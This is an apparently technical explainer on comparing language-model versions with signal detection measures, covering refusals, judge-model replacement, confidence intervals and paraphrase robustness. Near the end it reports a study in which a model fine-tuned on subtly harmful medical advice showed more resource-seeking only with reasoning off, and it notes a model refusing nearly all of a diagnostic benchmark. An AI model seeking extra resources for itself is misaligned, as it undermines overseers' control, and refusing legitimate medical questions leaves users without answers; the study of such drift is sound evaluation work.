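A comparison on shared questions still leaves out the ones Fable 5 refused. A hospital that needs an answer to every question has good reason to count refusals as failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them this way to keep the number of questions the same for every model and to stop models from raising their scores by skipping hard ones. The resulting score measures how useful the service is, but a stricter filter can lower it even when the model's medical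 knowledge hasn't changed.

### Too few answers to judge

On RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. One other response was unreadable, which left six to score. The first diagnosis was correct in four of those six, and the reported accuracy of 0.36% is those four divided by all 1,122 cases. Neither figure is useful for judging Fable 5's skill at diagnosis, because its accuracy could have been anywhere from under 1% to nearly 100% if it had answered every case.

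The researchers then tried a more neutral prompt on the refused cases. Fable 5 answered 104 of them and named the correct disease first in 39.4%, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full set. This comparison again uses different cases. Fable 5 tended to refuse cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children and to answer cases of autoimmune disease in adults, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Scoring the other models on the same 104 cases would make the comparison fair, but only for the kinds of case that Fable 5 will answer.

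When a model refuses some tasks, a statistical test cannot easily show that its score on the rest is comparable with other models' scores. In *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by agents, Fable 5 refused some tasks. *DISCERN* used eight other models' results to estimate how hard each task was. The average difficulty was 0.262 for tasks that Fable 5 answered and 0.309 for those it refused, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.47). The paper warns that this does not show the refusals were random. It reports the share of tasks answered beside the score and gives Fable 5 no overall score of its own. A separate score uses an Opus model's results for the refused tasks to estimate what a user would get from a service that switched models after a refusal.

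### Refusals on a yes/no test

On a yes/no test, refusals make both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate uncertain. Suppose the hypothetical developer's new version still had 130 hits and 32 false alarms, but had refused 20 of the 200 yes items and 20 of the 200 no items. Depending on how it would have answered the refused items, its hit rate could be from 65% to 75% and its false-alarm rate from 16% to 26%. The lowest possible d′, 1.03, combines the lowest hit rate with the highest false-alarm rate, and the highest, 1.67, does the reverse.

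With only 10% of the items refused, the developer could not tell whether sensitivity had risen or fallen from the old version's d′ of 1.37. The criterion would be equally unclear, anywhere from −0.02 to +0.30. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, reports worst-case bounds of this kind because one model declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none. The bounds narrow only if the tester can get answers to the refused items, for example through a version of the service with a different filter.

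## When the judge model is the one that changed

In many tests, a language model called the judge grades the answers of the model being tested. If a team scores an old model with one judge and its successor with a newer judge, a lower score could come from the new model or the new judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The team may not know that the judge changed. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the team might then withdraw a sound product, or blame the judge for a real decline and release a worse product.

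### How a judge's errors distort a pass rate

Let "pass" be the judge's yes. H is then the share of good answers that the judge passes, and F is the share of bad answers that it passes. If a share *p* of the tested model's answers are good, the observed pass rate is:

p_obs = H*p* + F(1 − *p*) = F + (H − F)*p*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with H = 0.9 and F = 0.3. A model with 50% good answers appears to have 60%, and one with 90% appears to have 84%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out only when the true rate is 75%.

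When one judge scores two models, F drops out of the difference between them:

Δp_obs = (H − F) × Δ*p*

The factor H − F, known as Youden's J, is therefore the share of a true difference that shows up in the judge's scores. This judge has a J of 0.6, so it shrinks the 40-point gap between those two models to 24 points. If J were zero, every model would get the same score on average.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's two models worked as judges, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before (0.80 and 0.30 for the old one, 0.65 and 0.16 for the new one). If 60% of a tested model's answers are good, the old judge passes 60.0% of them and the new judge 45.4%. The pass rate falls by about 15 points even though the answers are identical. But J is nearly the same for both judges (0.50 for the old one, 0.49 for the new one), so with either judge, a ten-point difference between two models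 in the share of good answers would appear as a difference of about five points in their pass rates. Pass rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge.

If the tester knows H and F, solving the formula for *p* removes the distortion:

*p* = (p_obs − F) / (H − F)

Estimating H and F requires human labels for a sample of answers. Dividing by J also magnifies error, so when J is 0.5, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a two-point error. In one example from Lee and colleagues, getting a confidence interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited judged answers.

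The formula for differences also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where this assumption fails. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 points. A new version that writes in a different style might also change the judge's error rates, so a tester should label answers from both versions.

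### Choosing a judge

Collot and colleagues argue that testers should choose the judge with the highest J, or equivalently the highest balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, two judges check 1,000 responses for policy violations, and 83 of the responses contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a slightly higher F1, but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). A true difference of ten points between two models would appear as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B.

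They also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges with random hit and false-alarm rates. They counted a judge as best if it put the most pairs of tested models in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for ordinary F1. For these simulations, the main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples for evaluating the judges, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

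Choosing by balanced accuracy still missed the best judge a quarter of the time, perhaps partly because J doesn't account for sampling noise. In another of the paper's examples, judge A catches 25% of violations with 2.5% false alarms, and judge B catches 20% with none. Collot and colleagues prefer A because its J is 0.225, against 0.20 for B. But suppose two models violate the policy in 15% and 25% of 1,000 responses each. The measured gap would average 2.25 points with a standard error of 1.14 under judge A, and 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.88 under judge B. B's gap is smaller but easier to distinguish from chance. When violations are uncommon, a low false-alarm rate can therefore be more useful than a comparison of J values would indicate.

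### How much a new judge moves the scores

Changing the judge model sometimes barely affects scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded answers to cybersecurity questions that GPT-5.4 had already judged. The two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points.

Judges have more room to disagree on open-ended work. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon et al., 2026) used judge models to compare code written by agents with the code that engineers had adopted. Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but ranked the agents in the same order. A pass mark chosen for one judge would therefore be wrong for the other.

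Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in the kind of error they make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to very hard exam questions against an answer key. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that passed a wrong answer, rather than failing a right one, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. More detailed instructions lowered that share by 29 points. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge's errors can distort a pass rate by at most 3.5 points, but many differences between model versions are no larger than that.

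New grading rules can have the same effect as a new judge. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied updated criteria to 800 saved attempts at airline customer-service tasks. This changed 77 verdicts and shifted models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

### Three judge replacements

The most detailed study of judge replacement is Zhang and Yang (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter, using three pairs of open models whose weights could not change during the study. They registered their prompts and analysis plans before collecting each batch of scores.

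The judges scored 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, which human reviewers had already assessed. Of these, 48 served as anchors, a fixed set for comparing the two versions. Twelve anchors were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. Zhang and Yang sampled the other 300 proposals, called the pool, without regard to flaws. The study used 14,882 calls to the judges.

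The table gives the change in strictness in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the new judge was stricter. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within each group, so it resembles d′. The pool figures use 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and all 300 for Mistral.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
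|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness, anchors | −0.31 (−0.49 to −0.15) | +0.30 (0.01 to 0.61) | −0.65 (−0.96 to −0.34) |
| Strictness, pool | −0.33 (−0.43 to −0.24) | +0.11 (−0.03 to 0.26) | −0.45 (−0.62 to −0.29) |
| Separation | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Top 30% of pool replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Tied pairs in pool | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on both sets. Gemma became stricter on the anchors, but its change on the pool was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral's average also rose, but mainly because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score.

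Giving both versions identical factual notes about each proposal narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD for Qwen and Gemma, and irrelevant notes narrowed it at least as much. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from a difference in what the versions knew about the proposals.

These results show that a newer judge is not always stricter, but three pairs are too few to establish which direction is typical. The direction also depends on the task. When the same judges reviewed code, Qwen's shift almost disappeared (−0.08 SD).

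### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new judge can fail to match the old one. Its scores can all move up or down (a moved origin), it can rank the items differently (a changed order), or it can stop giving different items different scores (lost resolution).

A shift in the origin of the judge's scale corresponds to a change in criterion, and moving the pass mark by the same amount undoes it. Zhang and Yang put Qwen in this category, but it fits only loosely. Its separation between sound and flawed anchors rose, which a change in criterion cannot explain, although 12 anchors of each kind are too few to measure the rise well. The ranking also changed somewhat. Replacing the judge changed 37% of the top 30%, while running the same version twice changed 24% to 29%.

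A criterion shift cannot change the order in which a judge ranks proposals, but a changed order does not by itself show whether sensitivity rose or fell. The new Gemma was stricter than the old one by 0.80 SD on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the strongest third, which Zhang and Yang classify as a changed order. The change also looks like an improvement, because the new version's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. In other cases, the order can change without affecting d′ or c. For example, a judge could reorder the good proposals among themselves, and so change which ones win funding, without altering H, F or AUC.

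Mistral-Small 3.2 still detected flaws but failed to turn its assessments into useful scores. Its written reasons remained specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for sound ones, whereas the old version had listed more for the sound ones. The lost resolution looks like a loss of sensitivity because identical scores cannot separate good proposals from bad ones. It resembles the case of the small Qwen model that answered yes to all 1,200 logic problems, except that no new threshold can help here because the scores are tied. If Mistral had reported only pass or fail, H and F would have been both close to 0 or both close to 1, and a tester could have mistaken the collapse for an extreme criterion.

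The collapse depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised Mistral's separation on the anchors from 0.24 to 0.92. On code review, the model used a normal range of scores and separated correct from faulty code about as well as its predecessor. In FLIPACT, where this release is labelled 2506, it also judged proposed actions about as well as release 2501 but approved them more readily.

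The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is less informative than it looks. Because 86% of pairs are tied, which proposals rank in the top 30% depends largely on the tie-breaking rule. In another of the paper's analyses, restricted to 220 proposals, turnover was no more than 52% for any of the three pairs.

### Checking a judge before switching

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which the old and new judges both score a set of anchors several times. The tester makes three checks in order.

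| Check | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | One score makes up more than half of the total, or separation is below 0.30 | Do not use the new judge |
| Order | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Origin | Pass/fail decisions differ on more than 10% of anchors | Use the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale |

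The resolution check needs both of its warning signs, low separation and a high share of identical scores. When Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors, separation alone detected the Mistral collapse only 51% of the time, while the share of identical scores was far above its limit. For healthy judges, about 24 anchors were enough, as long as they included both sound and flawed items.

Zhang and Yang fixed the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 SD on the anchors, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash by 0.42 SD. Neither had lost resolution, and the audit recommended conversion for both. On the pool, the two GPT versions disagreed on 33% of pass/fail decisions, and conversion reduced this to 19%.

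Applied literally, however, the order check would have required rescoring for the GPT pair rather than conversion. The rank correlation between the two versions on the anchors was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version had with itself. The Qwen pair fails the same check on the pool, with 0.61 against 0.70 and 0.68. The choice between rescoring and conversion matters because conversion corrects averages much better than individual verdicts. For Qwen, a conversion fitted to 40 or more pool proposals typically removed at least three quarters of the average gap, but even one fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another. A developer who has saved the old model's answers can avoid conversion by having one judge grade both models' answers.

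A company that monitors a live product needs to repeat the check, because its judge may change at any time. Li's method mixes a fixed set of human-labelled anchors into the stream of items to be judged. The product cannot affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores drift, the judge has changed. Simulations tested the method on a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

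## Deciding from the data what changed

Once a tester has confirmed that the judge and the scoring program stayed the same, they still have to determine whether the two versions differ in d′, in c or in both. They can calculate both measures from any hit rate and false-alarm rate, even if the test was far too small to support a conclusion. In a sound analysis, the tester fixes the test conditions, counts every outcome, calculates d′ and c for each version and an interval for each difference, and only then classifies the change.

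### Fixing the conditions and counting the outcomes

Both versions need the same items, prompt, reasoning setting, temperature and token limit, and these should match the conditions in which people will use the model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier answers. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. A score based on one answer per question then has the same variance as before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it. At the original temperature, averaging four answers to each question would halve the variance.

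The tester should also run the old version twice and compare the two runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test because the true difference is zero. On questions about whether a model would seek extra resources for itself, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance.

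Always choosing the highest-scoring token does not completely remove this variation. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, reran four models this way with identical settings, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the answers to reworded maths questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. They attribute this to the software that runs the models.

For each version and each kind of item, the tester then counts the yes answers, no answers, refusals, unreadable answers and runs that reached the token limit. If non-answers are common, the resulting bounds on H and F can be wider than the sampling error, and a statistical test won't narrow them.

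### Putting intervals on the differences

The variance of d′ is approximately:

Var(d′) ≈ H(1 − H)/(n₁φ(z_H)²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀φ(z_F)²)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of yes and no items, z_H and z_F are z(H) and z(F), and φ is the height of the normal curve at each of those values. The first and second fractions are the variances of z(H) and z(F). Since c is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F), its variance is a quarter of the sum of the two fractions. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, credits the method to Gourevitch and Galanter.

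The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If the two versions' answers are independent, their variances add. For the hypothetical developer's 200 yes items and 200 no items, this gives:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.37 ± 0.27 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | +0.01 ± 0.38 |
| c | −0.16 ± 0.13 | +0.30 ± 0.14 | +0.46 ± 0.19 |

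The criterion clearly moved, by between 0.27 and 0.66. The change in d′ could be anything from −0.37 to +0.40. A fall of 0.37 would lower a neutral model's accuracy from 75% to 69%, which many developers would want to know.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the developer, that is 0.55 in d′ and 0.27 in c. Halving either figure would take four times as many items.

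The precision of d′ also depends on the criterion. In Schwarz's example, an observer sees 14 signals and 14 non-signals. With 10 hits and 4 false alarms, d′ is 1.13 and its standard error is 0.50. With 13 hits and 9 false alarms, d′ is almost the same, at 1.10, but the standard error is 0.61. Only the first result is significantly better than chance. An update that moves only the criterion can therefore make an unchanged ability harder to demonstrate.

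### Classifying the change

To say that something stayed the same, the tester needs a margin, which is the largest change that can be ignored, and should set it before the run. The two intervals then lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion only | 95% interval excludes zero | 90% interval lies inside the margin |
| Sensitivity only | 90% interval lies inside the margin | 95% interval excludes zero |
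| Both | 95% interval excludes zero | 95% interval excludes zero |
| Undecided | Any other combination | Any other combination |

On a very large test, an interval can exclude zero and still lie inside the margin. The change is then real but too small to matter, so it counts as no change. If the intervals for both measures lie inside their margins, neither measure has changed materially.

With a margin of 0.2 for d′, the developer's result is undecided. The criterion moved, but sensitivity may have moved as well. The comparison of DeepSeek V3.2 with V4 Pro is also undecided.

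Classifying the change from the estimates alone is unreliable. In the earthquake study, Zhou set a rule that a change counts as a pure criterion shift if d′ moves by no more than 0.10 and c moves by more than 0.10. On a test the size of the developer's, two versions with identical sensitivity would meet the d′ condition only 39% of the time, and two versions whose true d′ differed by 0.3 would still meet it 13% of the time.

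If both bias and capability appear to have changed, the tester should check further, because d′ can move with the criterion when the evidence for yes items and no items has different spreads. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* examined 11 datasets on human vision. In that study, d′ from yes/no answers averaged 1.85, while d_a, which allows for unequal spreads, averaged 1.43 when calculated from confidence ratings. The overestimate was larger for people with stricter criteria, so the tester should check any apparent gain in a stricter model against graded scores.

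If sensitivity really did change, the tester should report c/d′ as well as c, because the same c no longer describes the same behaviour.

### Showing that sensitivity stayed the same

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing changed. A small or noisy test often fails to reject that assumption, so a non-significant result does not show that two versions are equal. Equivalence testing instead assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin, and checks whether the data rule this out.

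The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and the other to rule out a fall of that size. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to the 90% interval lying entirely inside the margin. The developer's 90% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.31 to +0.34, so the data rule out changes larger than 0.34 but not changes of 0.2.

Choosing the margin means judging how large a change matters in practice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. A change of 0.2 in d′ would change the accuracy of a neutral model like the developer's by about 3 percentage points.

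To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test when the true change is zero, the developer needs a standard error no larger than the margin divided by 2.92 (1.64 + 1.28), which is 0.068 for a margin of 0.2. At the developer's hit and false-alarm rates, that takes about 3,300 items for d′, half of them yes items. If d′ had changed by 0.1, which is still inside the margin, the same chance of passing would take about 9,500 items. For c, a margin of 0.2 needs a quarter as many items in each case.

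*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula for accuracy but uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. When the true difference is zero, either of the two tests can fail, so the smaller value gives a 60% chance of passing instead of the intended 80%. Using 0.84 would be right if only one of the tests could fail.

### Resampling items that belong together

The calculation so far treats the two versions' answers as independent, but both versions answered the same questions. If they tend to find the same items easy, their errors partly cancel in the comparison. Miller shows that the variance of a difference falls by twice the covariance between the versions. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example states a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

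To use the pairing, the developer has to save each answer as well as the totals. Suppose the item-by-item results were:

| Old answer → new answer | Yes items | No items |
|---|---|---|
| Yes → yes | 125 | 27 |
| Yes → no | 35 | 33 |
| No → yes | 5 | 5 |
| No → no | 35 | 135 |

The totals are the same as before, but the interval for the change in d′ narrows from ±0.38 to ±0.26, and the one for c from ±0.19 to ±0.13. Bounding the change in d′ within 0.2 now takes about 1,550 items instead of about 3,300.

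The table also shows ten items where the answer changed from no to yes, against the general trend. Raising the threshold could not have caused any of these changes if the evidence had stayed the same. The developer can check whether ten is more than noise by comparing it with the number of reversals between two runs of the old version.

A paired bootstrap gives the intervals without a formula for the covariance. A program draws 200 yes items and 200 no items at random from the originals, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It keeps both versions' answers to each item it draws, recalculates d′ and c for each version, and records the two differences. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences in each measure forms the interval for that measure. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average score but useful for more complicated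 measures, and d′ is one of these.

Some items also depend on one another. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may answer several questions about it incorrectly. In Miller's analysis of one model's answers, allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole passages with all their questions, or whole pairs if the test is built from paired items. Kaplan had a language model write six paraphrases of most questions and resampled each question together with its paraphrases. Laubrock resampled groups of texts from the same source.

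Software can do much of this for ordinary scores. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that compares models on the same questions and adjusts for repeated answers.

### Estimating both changes in one regression

A probit regression estimates the same quantities and makes it easier to add other factors, such as topic. It predicts z(P), where P is the probability that the model says yes:

z(P) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂V + b₃TV

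T is +½ for yes items and −½ for no items, and V is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. For the old version, z(H) is b₀ + b₁/2 and z(F) is b₀ − b₁/2. The difference between them, b₁, is the old version's d′, and its c is −b₀. The change in c between versions is −b₂, and the change in d′ is the interaction b₃. In the developer's data, b₂ is −0.46 and b₃ is +0.01.

*Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used a regression of this kind to compare students with and without dyslexia. An overall effect of group meant that the two groups used different criteria, while an interaction between group and item type meant that they differed in how well they could tell correct spellings from errors.

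The coding of T affects what the coefficients mean. Many analysts code no items as 0 and yes items as 1. The coefficient for version is then the change in z(F), which measures the threshold from the centre of the no items instead of from the midpoint. Suppose the new version had produced 130 hits but still 60 false alarms. With 0/1 coding, b₂ would be exactly zero, although c would have risen by 0.23. *Bodily action penetrates affective perception*, a study of how people detect facial emotion, gives the conversion for a single condition: c = −(2 × intercept + slope)/2.

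The regression has the same problem with repeated items as the simple formula, so its standard errors should also come from a paired, clustered bootstrap. Studies of people often add a random term for each participant. Adding one for each test item would change the unit of d′, because when a model always gives the same answer to the same item, d′ is measured in units of the variation between items.

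### Rates near 0 or 1

When a rate is close to 0 or 1, φ, the height of the normal curve, is tiny, and the variance formula divides by its square. The table shows how the standard error of z(F) grows on the developer's 200 no items.

| False alarms | Rate, F | Standard error of z(F) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.34 |

The last rows are too optimistic because the formula becomes unreliable there. For one false alarm in 200, the exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.01% to 2.8%, which puts z(F) anywhere between −3.66 and −1.92. Even if the hit rate were known perfectly, the interval for d′ would be more than 1.7 wide. GPT-4's June 2023 d′ has this problem because it was based on a single false alarm.

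With no false alarms, F could be anywhere from 0 to 1.8%, so d′ has no upper limit. The log-linear correction makes d′ finite but adds no information. The bootstrap is misleading here because every resample also contains no false alarms, so it shows no uncertainty about F.

For such cases, Schwarz recommends a different calculation, which takes the total number of yes answers as given and works out how unevenly they would be expected to fall between the two kinds of item. This gives an exact interval for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a yes on the two kinds of item. The interval has a finite lower limit even with no false alarms, so it can show that some ability remains. The method does not measure bias, so the tester still has to describe the criterion separately.

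Collecting more informative answers usually helps more than using a cleverer calculation. The tester can use a separate set of items to find a wording that draws a mixture of yes and no answers from both versions, then use that wording to test both. If the service provides the scores for "yes" and "no", the tester can instead calculate AUC from the margin between them for each item. Otherwise, a forced-choice test avoids the extreme threshold.

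The criterion, c, is also poorly measured at the extremes. With 200 items of each kind and the log-linear correction, c cannot go beyond ±2.81, however strongly the model prefers one answer. Laubrock flagged cases where a model gave the same answer to at least 98% of the texts, because c can hardly change any further at that point.

### Asking each question in several wordings

When a test uses only one wording of each question, a change in performance on that wording can look like a change in the model. Faghih and colleagues addressed this by asking each question in at least five ways with the same meaning, across six benchmarks and more than 20 models. A language model wrote the alternatives and other language models checked them. Human annotators agreed with the checks on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined.

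A question's accessibility is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A question counts as reliable if the model gets every tested wording right. Two changes that raise accuracy equally can have very different effects on reliability.

| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy (points) | Reliable questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next larger model, average of 10 steps | GSM8K (school maths) | +6.6 | +13.3 |
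| Next larger model, average of 9 steps | BFCL (use of software tools) | +6.6 | +10.1 |
| Reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B | MMLU (general knowledge) | +6.2 | −4.4 |

A version update could have the same effect, though none of these is one. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B scored higher on the standard wording of the knowledge questions, but there were fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording. Across six sizes of Qwen3, switching on reasoning lowered average accuracy on MMLU by only 3.0 points, but 25% of questions became more accessible, 32% became less accessible, and the share of reliable questions fell by 10.9 points.

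Wording usually affects correctness more than random variation does. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

For a yes/no test, the tester can calculate d′ and c for each wording and then average the changes. If c rises under every wording, the new version's response bias has shifted toward no in general. If c rises under only one, the update has probably changed how the model responds to that phrasing. The bootstrap must keep the answers to all wordings of an item together, because five wordings of 400 items give 2,000 answers but at most 400 independent items.

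Evaluators can test several wordings without making more calls. Faghih and colleagues asked half the questions in two wordings each, which takes as many calls as an ordinary run, and estimated average performance about as precisely on five of the six benchmarks.

### Skills that another prompt would bring out

Test results apply only to the prompts and settings used, even when the test is large and paired and the interval is narrow. If d′ falls under all of them, the new version may still be able to do the task under another prompt. Faghih and colleagues found that, for the median model, 64% of the maths questions it got wrong in the standard wording were answered correctly in at least one other wording. That comparison would be useless on a yes/no test, because a model that guesses would get at least one of seven wordings right 99% of the time. On such a test, evidence that the model can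 still do the task has to come from a higher d′ or AUC under the new prompt.

In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) asked Coteach, a teaching tool built on Claude, to judge how much thinking school maths tasks demand. It classified 9 of 12 tasks correctly in October 2025 and 6 of 12 seven weeks later. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it again classified 9 correctly. This recovery suggests that much of the skill was still there, although Fox and colleagues describe the drop as a substantial loss of capability.

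The numbers are too small to show what changed. Coteach lost four tasks and gained one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time. The earlier version also never received the worked examples, so it might have improved with them too. A fair comparison would test both versions on every prompt.

A test that finds no change has the same limitation. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two models differed by 1.2 percentage points in how often they declined to seek extra resources (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. With reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice declined 30 points less often. Each model's weights were the same in both tests,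 so a company that turned reasoning off to save money would have seen a change that the first test seemed to rule out.
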